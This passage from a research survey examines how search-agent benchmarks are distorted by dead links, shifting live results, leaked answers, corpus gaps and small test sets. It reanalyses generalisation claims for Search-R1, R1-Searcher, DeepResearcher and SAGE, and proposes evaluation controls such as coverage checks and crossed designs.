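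Lost pages are more likely to affect multi-hop questions because these need several pages, though other pages may state the same facts. Wikipedia articles are probably more stable than the average web page, but 11% of the links in their reference sections no longer worked.

The Pew figures leave out some pages that a search system couldn't use. Pew counted a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine error codes, so pages that blocked automated visitors or whose content had completely changed still counted as accessible.

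*Beyond "[at]"* (2026), a study of the homepages of 17,712 computer science scholars, gives an idea of how common these other problems are. The researchers couldn't reach 8.8% of the homepages, and another 2.5% answered an ordinary request with a test meant to block automated visitors. Of the homepages they could reach, 26.0% redirected to another address, and 36.1% of those redirects no longer led to a page about the scholar. So about 9% of the reachable homepages loaded normally but had lost the relevant content.

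Such failures can make a benchmark score hard to interpret. *WebFovea* (2026) tested an agent on 100 tasks on live websites. Sixteen tasks used sites that the researchers couldn't reach from their network. In another 13, the reference answer no longer matched the site because the data had changed or the site used a different definition. Even a highly capable agent would fail these tasks. *TimeWarp* (2026) warns that websites are likely to restrict automated visitors further.

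### The same search with different results

Live results also vary between runs. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query within a short interval, and that results a week apart differed more. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), researchers repeated recorded requests to a range of live online services, and only 33% of the results were identical to the recorded ones. The share was 90% for software developers' tools but 19% to 25% for scholarly and government sources that rank their search results.

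Average scores can still be fairly stable. *PersonaTrail* (2026) ran two models three times each on live websites, and the standard deviation of the scores was at most 1.4 points. As with Ning and Li's index, the average can stay stable while the set of correctly answered questions changes. *RE-Searcher* (2025) ran agents based on Qwen2.5 twice and reports that the number of questions they answered correctly in only one run was about the same as the number they answered correctly in both. Agents based on GPT-4o were much more consistent, so consistency depends on the model as well as the search engine.

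*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends limiting the variation by testing all the agents within a short period and saving the search results. Researchers can also use a frozen collection of web pages, which makes a test repeatable but brings back the limits of a fixed corpus.

### Pages that contain the benchmark's answers

A search agent may find the test question and its answer online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this in six medical benchmarks. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found the answers online for 24% of the questions it attempted from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions. The share was under 3% on MedQA.

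The agent used the answers it found. On MedMCQA, 19% of its provisional answers were correct just before it found a leaked answer, and 79% were correct one turn later. The effect on the total score was smaller because the agent would have answered many of these questions correctly anyway. Leaving out the leaked questions lowers its score from 87% to about 85%.

Wang and colleagues report that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. That estimate looks too high for those questions, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added 2 points at most. The 4% seems to be the difference between the score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and the score on those where no benchmark-related links appeared in the search results (20.8%).

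A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

The study covers only medical questions, so it doesn't measure the effect on multi-hop datasets built from Wikipedia. The risk applies to those datasets too, because anyone can download HotpotQA's development questions with their answers. Blocking the sites that host datasets would remove only some of the leaks. In one case that Wang and colleagues traced, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and then abandoned its own reasoning.

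## Do scores on unseen datasets show that a system generalises?

Researchers usually train a search agent on a few datasets and test it on others, which they call "out-of-domain". They take a good score on these as evidence that the agent has learned to search, and not just to answer the kind of question it trained on. But a test can differ from training in four ways:

- **New questions:** the agent did not train on questions from the test dataset.
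- **A new corpus:** the agent searches different text, such as the live web instead of a 2018 snapshot.
- **A new search tool:** the agent gets its results from Google, for example, instead of a local retriever.
- **A new subject area:** the questions are about specialised science, for example, instead of general knowledge.

A better corpus or search tool can raise the score of any system, trained or not, so a higher score after such a change doesn't show that the agent learned anything general.

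New questions can also depend on evidence seen in training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes 1,200 test questions, none of which appeared in training. For 225 of them, all the gold evidence had appeared in training, and for another 282, some of it had. Only 693 (58%) depended entirely on new evidence.

### What is new in each test

Four papers make well-known claims of this kind: the Search-R1 paper (Jin and colleagues), *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) and *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026). All four teams used reinforcement learning to train small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

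| Agent | Training questions | Searched in training | Test | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | Wiki-18 | Five other datasets, on Wiki-18 | Questions |
| R1-Searcher | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | KILT's 2019 Wikipedia | MuSiQue and Bamboogle, on the same text | Questions |
| R1-Searcher | As above | As above | Bamboogle, with Google | Questions, corpus, tool |
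| DeepResearcher | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Live web | MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA, on the live web | Questions |
| SAGE | 20,000 questions written by a language model | Wiki-18 | GAIA and BrowseComp, with Google | Questions, corpus, tool |
| SAGE | As above | As above | Humanity's Last Exam, with Google | All four |

GAIA is a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, and BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web.

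### New questions on the same Wikipedia

Jin and colleagues used the same corpus and retriever throughout. The table gives exact-match scores for their best 7-billion-parameter agent and two comparison systems. One is an untrained model that answers after a single search. The other was trained on the same questions as Search-R1 but had no search engine.

| Dataset | In training? | Single search, untrained | Trained without search | Search-R1 | Gain over single search |
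|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Yes | 34.9 | 29.7 | 48.0 | 13.1 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 29.9 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 13.4 |
| TriviaQA | No | 58.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 | 5.3 |
| PopQA | No | 39.2 | 20.2 | 45.7 | 6.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | No | 23.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| MuSiQue | No | 5.8 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Bamboogle | No | 20.8 | 29.6 | 43.2 | 22.4 |

The average gain was 13.3 points on the two training datasets and 12.5 points on the other five. This is good evidence that the training helps with new questions answerable from the same Wikipedia snapshot.

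Some of Search-R1's improvement on Bamboogle probably comes from better reasoning or recall rather than better searching, because the model trained without a search engine scored 8.8 points higher there than the untrained model with a search engine.

The benefit also depends on the starting model. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained from a base model, which has had no instruction training, beat a single search by only 0.2 points on MuSiQue and 0.8 on Bamboogle. With the same training, an instruction-tuned model of that size gained 18.4 points on Bamboogle.

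Song and colleagues also say their agent generalises well to new datasets, but the size of its advantage depends on the comparison. All the systems in the next table use Llama 3.1 8B and KILT's Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers. ReARTeR explores many possible search paths for each question.

| Dataset | In training? | Single search | ReARTeR | R1-Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yes | 39.8 | 43.4 | 74.6 |
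| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Yes | 21.2 | 36.4 | 62.8 |
| Bamboogle | No | 21.6 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| MuSiQue | No | 9.8 | 25.2 | 28.2 |

R1-Searcher scored far above a single search on all four datasets. Its lead over ReARTeR was 26 to 31 points on the training datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 3 to 6 points on the other two. Some of what it learned may therefore be specific to how the training datasets phrase their questions and answers.

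The best evidence of transfer in the paper comes from training Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset at a time. The model trained only on HotpotQA answered 54.3% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, compared with 47.5% for the model trained only on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On Bamboogle, they scored 50.4% and 32.8% respectively. Song and colleagues suggest that 2WikiMultiHopQA has too little variety, which is plausible because its questions were generated from templates. Training on a varied dataset can evidently help more with new questions than training on a narrow dataset of the same type as those questions.

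### What the 18.2% gain on Bamboogle means

Song and colleagues then gave their Qwen agent Google search, which it had not used in training, and reported an 18.2% improvement on Bamboogle over local search. They don't say whether this gain is relative or in percentage points.

The 18.2% improvement is almost certainly relative. With 125 questions, the difference between two single runs has to be a multiple of 0.8 points, and 18.2 is not. The agent answered 66 questions correctly (52.8%) with local search. Twelve more correct answers would be an 18.2% relative increase and would raise the score to 62.4%, so the gain is about 9.6 points. The paper's other headline gains are relative too. For example, its 48.2% improvement on HotpotQA is a rise from 50.6% to 75.0%.

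Twelve questions is a small number to base a conclusion on. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 50% on Bamboogle's 125 questions has a 95% margin of error of 8.8 points either way. With 500 questions, the margin would be 4.4 points. The difference between two Bamboogle scores near 50% has a margin of about 12 points if the runs are treated as independent.

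That margin is too wide when both runs use the same questions, because some questions are easy or hard for both systems. A better test is to count the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If Google search corrected 21 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong, chance alone would produce a net change of at least 12 about 4% of the time. If the counts were 30 and 18, the net gain would still be 12, but chance would produce a change that large about 11% of the time. Song and colleagues don't report these counts.

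Researchers have drawn conclusions from smaller differences. Song and colleagues compared two training algorithms and suggest that one may generalise better, partly because it scored 56.0% on Bamboogle and the other 50.4%, a difference of seven questions. *Dr-DCI* (2026) reports a score of 64% on only 50 of the questions, which has a margin of error of about 13 points. Averaging several attempts, as Zhao and colleagues did, reduces the error from variation in a model's answers but not the error from having so few questions.

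### Better searching or better sources?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to search KILT's Wikipedia step by step. Their system, CoRAG, scored 11 to 15 points higher on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue than Search-o1, which prompted a 32-billion-parameter model to write its own Bing searches without further training. On Bamboogle, however, Search-o1 scored 56.0% and CoRAG 54.4%.

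The CoRAG paper reports that Bamboogle scores vary considerably between runs, and that some questions need knowledge newer than the Wikipedia dump, which gives a system with a commercial search engine an advantage. This is plausible, but the difference in scores was only two questions, and the paper doesn't give the number of questions that need newer facts. CoRAG's score ranged from 37.6% to 54.4% depending on how many chains of searches it tried and how long they were.

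The results of Wang, Chen and colleagues also raise a doubt about R1-Searcher's reported 11.4% lead over Search-o1. That lead implies a score of 56.0% for Search-o1, the same as the exact-match score they list for it. If Song and colleagues used that score, they compared it with their own agent's score on a looser measure, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer.

Two other comparisons show how much scores on Bamboogle depend on the source of information. Zheng and colleagues ran Search-o1 with Qwen2.5-7B on a local corpus and on the live web. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher++*, did the same with three trained agents, including Search-R1 and their own earlier R1-Searcher. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini marked correct in both papers.

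| System | Trained to search? | Local corpus | Live web | Extra questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-o1 | No | 38.4 | 53.6 | 19 |
| Search-R1 | Yes | 56.0 | 67.2 | 14 |
| R1-Searcher | Yes | 54.4 | 68.8 | 18 |
| R1-Searcher++ | Yes | 59.2 | 76.0 | 21 |

The untrained system gained about as much from the web as the trained agents did, so the improvement with Google is not evidence that training generalises. The gain on Bamboogle also seems unusually large. On the six other datasets that Zheng and colleagues tested, moving Search-o1 to the web changed its score by −2.3 to +8.4 points.

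Newer facts are only one possible reason for the gain. A commercial search engine may rank pages better, and web pages include tables and infoboxes that a text-only corpus leaves out. In both papers by Song and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini summarised the web pages before the agent read them. It therefore did part of the agent's reading, and it could have added facts from its training, since it answered 28% of Bamboogle questions correctly without search.

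Larger models remember even more of the answers. In tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 49.6% on Bamboogle without retrieved passages and 53.6% with passages from KILT's Wikipedia, a difference of five questions. For a model like this, a Bamboogle score is weak evidence about either the corpus or the ability to search.

### Does Bamboogle need more than Wikipedia?

Zheng and colleagues make a stronger claim than Wang, Chen and colleagues. They argue that agents trained on a fixed corpus depend on the assumption "that all necessary information already exists" in it. In real use, they say, information may be absent, outdated or spread across subjects that the corpus doesn't cover. They say their web-trained agent does so well on Bamboogle because its questions "specifically require knowledge beyond Wikipedia's coverage".

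The general criticism is fair, and the missing gold documents in Wiki-18 are a good example of the problem. But their own results make the claim about Bamboogle doubtful. R1-Searcher scored 54.4% with the 2019 snapshot and 65.6% when they ran it with Bing restricted to English Wikipedia. *SimpleDeepSearcher* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.8% for the same agent with an online search engine, only four more correct answers than with Bing and Wikipedia. Most of the improvement therefore seems possible with Wikipedia alone, through newer pages, fuller pages or a better search engine. This comparison is rough because the scores come from three papers with somewhat different set-ups.

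An agent can score higher than the early agents did even when it searches only Wiki-18. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.8% on Bamboogle for a 7-billion-parameter agent that searched this 2018 snapshot. Some of its answers may have come from memory, but gaps in the corpus can't be the main reason that other agents scored around 55%.

Zhao and colleagues found no consistent loss on Bamboogle when they replaced Wiki-fixed with Wiki-18. This counts against the idea that any large gap in the corpus lowers Bamboogle scores. But it doesn't contradict Wang, Chen and colleagues, because the repair didn't target Bamboogle. A fact too recent for Wiki-18 would probably be missing from both corpora. Settling the matter would require checking the evidence for all 125 questions, which is a small job.

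### Is training on the live web necessary?

DeepResearcher scored 72.8% on Bamboogle with live search, while Search-R1 scored 57.6% with its local corpus. The difference is 15.2 points, the same amount the untrained Search-o1 gained by moving to the web. The comparison therefore can't show how much of DeepResearcher's lead comes from its training.

The comparison with R1-Searcher is more like-for-like because both agents used live search. DeepResearcher led by 7.2 points on Bamboogle, a difference of nine questions. This is the source of the paper's headline claim of "up to 7.2 points" over agents trained on a fixed corpus. But R1-Searcher could search only Wikipedia and received a summary of the first three results, while DeepResearcher could open any page it chose. The other headline figure, an improvement of up to 28.9 points over untrained systems, comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of DeepResearcher's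 training datasets.

DeepResearcher led the better Search-R1 agent by 1.0 points on MuSiQue and 5.7 on PopQA, the two larger unseen datasets, with 512 questions each. Both leads are within the margin of error for independent runs.

Zheng and colleagues removed every training question that the base model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts without search, so the agent had to search to earn most of its rewards. They didn't filter the test questions this way, so some correct test answers may still have come from memory.

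They conclude that training on the live web is a "fundamental requirement" for robust research ability. Zhang, He and colleagues report results for ASearcher, another search agent, that don't support this. They trained one version with local search and another with web search, then evaluated both on two tests using the live web. A question counted as correct if at least one of four attempts was right.

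| Agent | Searched in training | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | Local corpus | 26.2 | 43.0 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| SearchGym | Invented documents | 42.7 | 49.0 |

Web training raised ASearcher's score on GAIA but lowered it on xbench-DeepSearch, a set of difficult research questions. The SearchGym agent scored highest on both tests, although it had never searched the web or real Wikipedia pages in training. Both tests are small (GAIA has only 103 questions here), so the agents' ranking is uncertain. Even so, the results suggest that an agent can work on the live web without training on it.

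### From Wikipedia to Google: SAGE

Xu and colleagues tested a larger change, replacing the local retriever with Google after training. They first used a language model to write difficult questions from Wiki-18 and trained agents to answer them from the same corpus. For comparison, they tested agents trained on older datasets, also with Google. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter agents.

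| Training questions | GAIA | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 14.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| MuSiQue | 15.6 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| SAGE | 24.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

Xu and colleagues trained a model on a fixed corpus and tested it with Google search. Their results show which training questions worked better, but not whether any of the training helped with Google search, because they didn't test the model without training. They nevertheless see a promising sign that training on a fixed corpus transfers well to a different search tool.

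Agents trained on the SAGE questions did better on GAIA than those trained on MuSiQue, but the counts of correct answers are small. The paper gives test sizes of 103 questions for GAIA and 200 for BrowseComp, though its percentages fit 96 and 192. With the smaller sizes, the 7-billion-parameter SAGE agent answered 23 GAIA questions correctly and the MuSiQue agent answered 15. For the 3-billion-parameter agents, the counts were 18 and 13. On BrowseComp, the three 7-billion-parameter agents answered three, four and five questions correctly, which is far too few to rank them.

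On Humanity's Last Exam, the MuSiQue agent did better than the SAGE agent. Xu and colleagues attribute the modest gains there to the move to highly specialised scientific questions. The exam is the only one of their tests with a clearly new subject area, and its results give little support for generalisation to new subjects.

A less prominent test in the same paper is more convincing. Xu and colleagues tested three agents on 300 questions from *FRAMES*, a set of multi-hop questions written by people, using a 2023 Wikipedia dump to match the dataset. The questions and the dump were new to the agents, but the retriever was the same as in training. The SAGE agent scored 32.3%, compared with 26.2% and 25.0% for the agents trained on older datasets. All three searched the same dump, so its coverage doesn't explain the difference.

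### Evidence that the skill transfers

Success with an unfamiliar search tool is still evidence of a skill. R1-Searcher was trained on 100-word Wikipedia passages from a local retriever, and an agent that had learned only to exploit that retriever might have failed with Google. The fair comparison is with an untrained system that uses the same tool. Sun and colleagues make this comparison, using GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers.

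| Dataset | Search-o1, untrained | R1-Searcher | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 59.2 | 68.8 | +9.6 |
| MuSiQue | 20.6 | 26.8 | +6.2 |
| *FRAMES* | 35.0 | 40.3 | +5.3 |
| GAIA | 21.4 | 20.4 | −1.0 |

R1-Searcher had not trained on any of these datasets or with an online search engine. It led on all three sets of multi-hop questions, which suggests that what it learned from a fixed Wikipedia corpus is useful elsewhere. On GAIA, whose tasks are more varied, it answered one question fewer than Search-o1, the untrained system. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Searcher started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and Search-o1 used the instruction-tuned version.

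Training may matter less for larger models. Sun and colleagues' trained agent beat Search-o1 on Bamboogle by 17.6 points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but by only 1.6 points with the 32-billion-parameter one. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, higher than every trained 7-billion-parameter agent in their comparison.

SearchGym is the strongest evidence of a general skill, because it rules out one of the main alternative explanations, that the agent learned useful facts during training. Zhang, He and colleagues created about 3,600 documents about invented people, places and organisations, and wrote more than 41,000 questions from them. They kept a link between two documents only if at least 5 of 15 test searches found the linked document, so that an agent could find the evidence for every question. Because the training facts are invented, any improvement on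 real questions has to come from better searching, reasoning or answering.

Zhang, He and colleagues then tested a Qwen2.5-7B SearchGym agent on seven datasets with Wiki-18. It averaged 58.6%, compared with 52.6% for the best Search-R1 agent, which had trained on that corpus. The agents also differed in other ways. For example, the SearchGym agent could open whole documents, and its reported score comes from its best checkpoint, which tends to raise a score slightly.

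A comparison within the paper avoids most of these problems. The agent was trained in two stages, first on simple questions and then on more complex ones. After the first stage, it solved 29 of the 103 GAIA tasks at least once in four attempts, and after both stages it solved 44. The model, search tool and test were the same, and the extra training used only invented documents. This is good evidence that practice with complex searches transfers to the live web, although the paper doesn't include results for the untrained model with the same tools.

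Zhang, He and colleagues also argue that mismatches between questions and a real snapshot make training unstable, citing a Search-R1 training run that collapsed after about 160 steps. Mismatches can't be the whole explanation, because Jin and colleagues trained on the same data with two algorithms and training collapsed with only one of them.

### Which conclusions survive

Search-R1's claim holds in a narrow sense, because training on two datasets improved its answers to new questions about the same Wikipedia snapshot. R1-Searcher shows that an agent can use a tool it never trained on, in this case Google. Its lead over an untrained system that also used Google supports that conclusion, but the 18.2% gain does not. DeepResearcher shows that training on the live web can produce a good agent, but it doesn't show that such training is necessary. SAGE shows that the choice of training questions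 probably matters, but not how much training on Wikipedia helps an agent on the web. None of the four papers gives good evidence of transfer to a new subject area.

Comparisons on a single corpus are still useful when that corpus is old and incomplete. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026), for example, all the systems in each comparison search the same text, so a clear lead can't come from access to newer pages. On the multi-hop datasets that text is Wiki-18, and the baselines that need a retriever use the same retrievers. A lead could still shrink or disappear on another corpus, as the differences between training methods did when Zhao and colleagues replaced Wiki-fixed with Wiki-18.

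## How can an evaluation separate the corpus from the system?

A single accuracy score depends on what the corpus contains, what the system retrieves from it, how well the model uses the retrieved text and what it learned in training. Five controls help separate these factors. The coverage check comes first because the other results are hard to interpret without knowing which questions the corpus contains answers to.

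### Check the coverage of each question

Researchers can either build a corpus around a set of questions or check existing questions against a corpus that somebody else collected. *BrowseComp-Plus* takes the first approach. BrowseComp's 1,266 web-research questions came with answers but no source pages, so the researchers had to find the evidence.

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it for web pages supporting every clue. It supplied pages for 1,142 questions.
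2. They saved the pages, and dropped 137 questions for which they couldn't save every page.
3. Annotators marked the text that supported each clue and judged whether the pages together answered the question. If not, they searched for more evidence. In the end, 830 questions passed.
4. To make searching harder, the researchers added pages that Google returned for simpler versions of the questions.

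The result is a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Fourteen annotators spent more than 400 hours on the checking. A third of the questions were dropped, probably not at random, since a question was more likely to be kept if o3 could find its evidence.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach. Its corpus, ClimbMix, has 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. AI agents split each of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions into separate facts, searched ClimbMix for each fact and looked for other answers that would also fit. One of the researchers then reviewed the results. Only 80 questions passed, 43 of them with changes to the question or answer. ClimbMix is about 5,500 times larger than the BrowseComp-Plus corpus, yet it fully supported fewer than a tenth of the questions. The true share is probably higher, because the agents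 used keyword search and could have missed evidence.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) sets tasks that each require a brief on the subject of a recent paper, and the gold documents are the works that paper cites. The corpus contains all of them, so a missed citation can't be due to a missing document. But only 656 of the 1,062 documents have their full text, so individual facts may still be absent.

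An audit also needs to cover the text the system can read, which may be less than the corpus contains. In the main BrowseComp-Plus tests, the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of questions, that part of the gold documents did not include the answer. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

### Score answerable and unanswerable questions separately

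With coverage labels, researchers can report accuracy separately for answerable questions (*s*) and unanswerable ones (*g*) instead of one average. A low *s* suggests a problem in the retriever or the generator, while a high *g* suggests that the system is answering from memory or guessing, or that the labels have gaps. Researchers also need to count refusals on the unanswerable questions.

A question can be answerable from one corpus but not another, so researchers comparing two corpora should report separate scores for questions answerable from both, from only one and from neither. Differences in coverage can't distort a comparison of systems on the questions answerable from both.

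Deleting the unanswerable questions takes less work, but then the test can't show how a system behaves when evidence is missing. Deletion can also make the test easier, because questions with more hops are more likely to lack a fact. If 6% of links lack support, independently of each other, deletion removes about 12% of two-hop questions and 22% of four-hop ones. This may explain part of the 4-point rise that Bänziger and colleagues found on MuSiQue when they left out questions with unsupported links.

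### Turn retrieval off

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran three models once with and once without search. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of their four datasets:

| Model | HotpotQA, closed-book | HotpotQA, with search | BrowseComp-Plus, closed-book | BrowseComp-Plus, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.7 | 94.6 | 52.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.8 | 65.7 | 16.3 | 27.5 |
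| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.5 | 70.1 | 5.0 | 16.3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol answered 183 of the 204 HotpotQA questions correctly without searching. Search could improve its score on only the other 21, so HotpotQA is now a poor test of how well such a model searches. It is still useful for small models. Qwen scored 9 points below Gemma without search and 4 points above it with search, which suggests that Qwen made better use of the search tool.

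The closed-book run and the search run should allow the same number of attempts. *LiveSearchBench* reports that closed-book models often matched search systems on older datasets, but the closed-book models had several attempts and the search systems had one.

However, researchers can't use a closed-book score in place of *g*. They can measure *g* directly by leaving the search tool on and hiding the evidence, as *LiveBrowseComp* did.

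### Supply the evidence

In the opposite test, the model receives all the gold evidence and doesn't have to search. If it still fails, the problem is in its reading, its reasoning, the evidence or the answer key. *BrowseComp-Plus* includes this test for two models. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Closed-book | Keyword search | Vector search | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
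| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | – |

GPT-4.1 scored 58 points higher when it was given the evidence than when it used vector search, so its main difficulty was finding the evidence. Annotators reviewed the 6.5% of questions it got wrong even with the evidence and confirmed that the documents contained the answers. Qwen3-32B trailed GPT-4.1 by 25 points when both had to search, but by only 10 when both were given the evidence. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, while GPT-4.1 searched almost nine times.

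Supplying the evidence also removes the misleading pages that a real search returns, so the score is an upper limit. Putting the other search results back, as Hu and colleagues did, would show how much those pages lower the score.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the evidence only for the 34 questions it had missed across their four datasets, and it then answered 32 of them correctly. This result probably overstates the benefit of providing the evidence, because a second attempt with ordinary search might also have fixed some of the misses. Repeating the 34 questions with search would show how many.

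### Run every system on every corpus

Papers often compare a new system's score on one corpus with an older system's published score on another. A crossed design runs both systems on both corpora, with the same questions and answer key.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An old corpus can answer 50% of the questions and a new one 90%. System A gets 60% of answerable questions right and 20% of the others. System B gets 52% and 22%. The formula for accuracy gives these scores:

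| | Old corpus | New corpus | Gain from new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 56 | 16 |
| System B | 37 | 49 | 12 |
| A's lead | 3 | 7 | |

The full table shows that A is better than B on both corpora, by 3 points on the old one and 7 on the new one. But if A's makers tested it only on the old corpus and B's makers tested theirs only on the new one, B would appear to win by 49 to 40. That 9-point lead is the 16 points A would gain from the new corpus, minus the 7 points by which B trails A there.

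A's lead also grows from 3 points to 7, because A depends more on having the evidence. Because the difference between the systems depends on the corpus (an interaction), no single number describes how much better A is.

Changing the retriever reversed the ranking of two models in *BrowseComp-Plus*. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 by 3.5 points with keyword search and lost by 7.5 with vector search. With 830 questions, a swing of 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

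With keyword search, enlarging the collection also reversed the order of two weak agents, Search-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Search-R1 went from three questions ahead to six behind. These differences are too small to undermine the paper's conclusion that the ranking is stable, though that conclusion rests on only two agents.

For trained agents, an evaluation can also vary the training corpus in combination with the other factors, as Zhao and colleagues did with Wiki-18 and Wiki-fixed. They also varied the format of search requests. On Qwen3-8B, GiGPO trailed Search-R1 by 2.3 points in one format and led by 3.0 in the other. Running each combination at least twice, as Ning and Li did with their web index, shows how much of a difference in scores is random.

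The questions must stay the same too. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the original collection, but on a smaller set of questions with ClimbMix. Comparing the two scores directly would mix the effect of the corpus with the effect of dropping questions. Outsiders also can't run a full crossed design on commercial products whose search engine they can't replace.

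### Questions about recent facts

As models learn more of the answers to old datasets, those datasets reveal less about search. *LiveSearchBench*, which generates new questions from changes to Wikidata, has three levels of difficulty:

- **One fact:** in which country will the ICLR 2026 conference take place?
- **Several conditions:** which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr?
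- **A vaguer condition and an extra step:** the question mentions "a Saudi Arabian club" instead of Al Nassr, and adds another club to identify the player.

The researchers made 300 questions from changes in late 2021 and 300 from changes between May and August 2025, then tested models with and without Google search. The table gives average exact-match scores, weighting the three levels equally.

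| Model | 2021 facts: closed-book | Standard retrieval | Search-R1 | 2025 facts: closed-book | Standard retrieval | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0 | 26.7 | 44.9 | 3.3 | 13.2 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 2.8 | 16.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 | 40.3 | 51.2 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9 | 52.8 | 54.8 | 7.0 | 26.6 | 28.4 |

Closed-book scores on the 2025 facts were only 3% to 7%, so the design did reduce the help from memory. But the paper's claim that retrieval helped much more with new facts is true only in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 7B, Search-R1 multiplied the closed-book score by 3.2 on old facts and 4.1 on new ones, but the gain was 35.2 points on old facts and 18.9 on new ones. The gain in points was larger for old facts in seven of the eight comparisons in the table.

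The new facts were evidently harder to find as well as harder to remember, perhaps because few web pages mentioned them yet. The real difference between new and old facts may be larger than the scores show, because some 2021 answers in the answer keys were probably out of date by the time of the test, which would lower the scores on old facts.

### Do agents search, or confirm what they already know?

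*LiveBrowseComp* first tests six models without tools on four existing benchmarks. The models answered between 20% and 62% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. The researchers then traced where the key information in each search query came from. For every model examined, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

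The paper concludes that agents often guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation. The closed-book scores make this plausible. The origin of the queries is weaker evidence, because an agent can also form a guess from the clues in the question, and testing such a guess is a sensible way to search.

To reduce the role of memory, the researchers had people write 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts concern subjects such as films, sports matches, earthquakes and software flaws. They excluded widely reported events and facts that might soon change, and dropped any question that one of three annotators could solve within 30 minutes.

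All 11 models scored below 2% closed-book. With web search, they scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its results show drops of 14 to 36. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, which is good evidence that the new questions are not simply harder.

Loss of memory is therefore a likely cause, but it doesn't explain the differences between models well. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% closed-book, almost twice GLM 5.1's 23.3%, so it should have lost much more. Instead it lost 32.4 points, slightly less than GLM 5.1's 34.1.

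The paper also says that rankings on the old test no longer reliably predict rankings on the new one. But the rank correlation was 0.74 (1 would mean the same order), and the same three models took the top three places on both tests. The clearest exception was DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last to sixth.

### Fixed and live testing

Testing with live web search is closer to what users face, but a fixed corpus makes the test repeatable. Scores can differ a lot between the two. GPT-5 scored 70.1% with the BrowseComp-Plus collection and vector search, and 59.9% with Google. The small collection probably makes the evidence easier to find, but the search tools also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the corpus alone.

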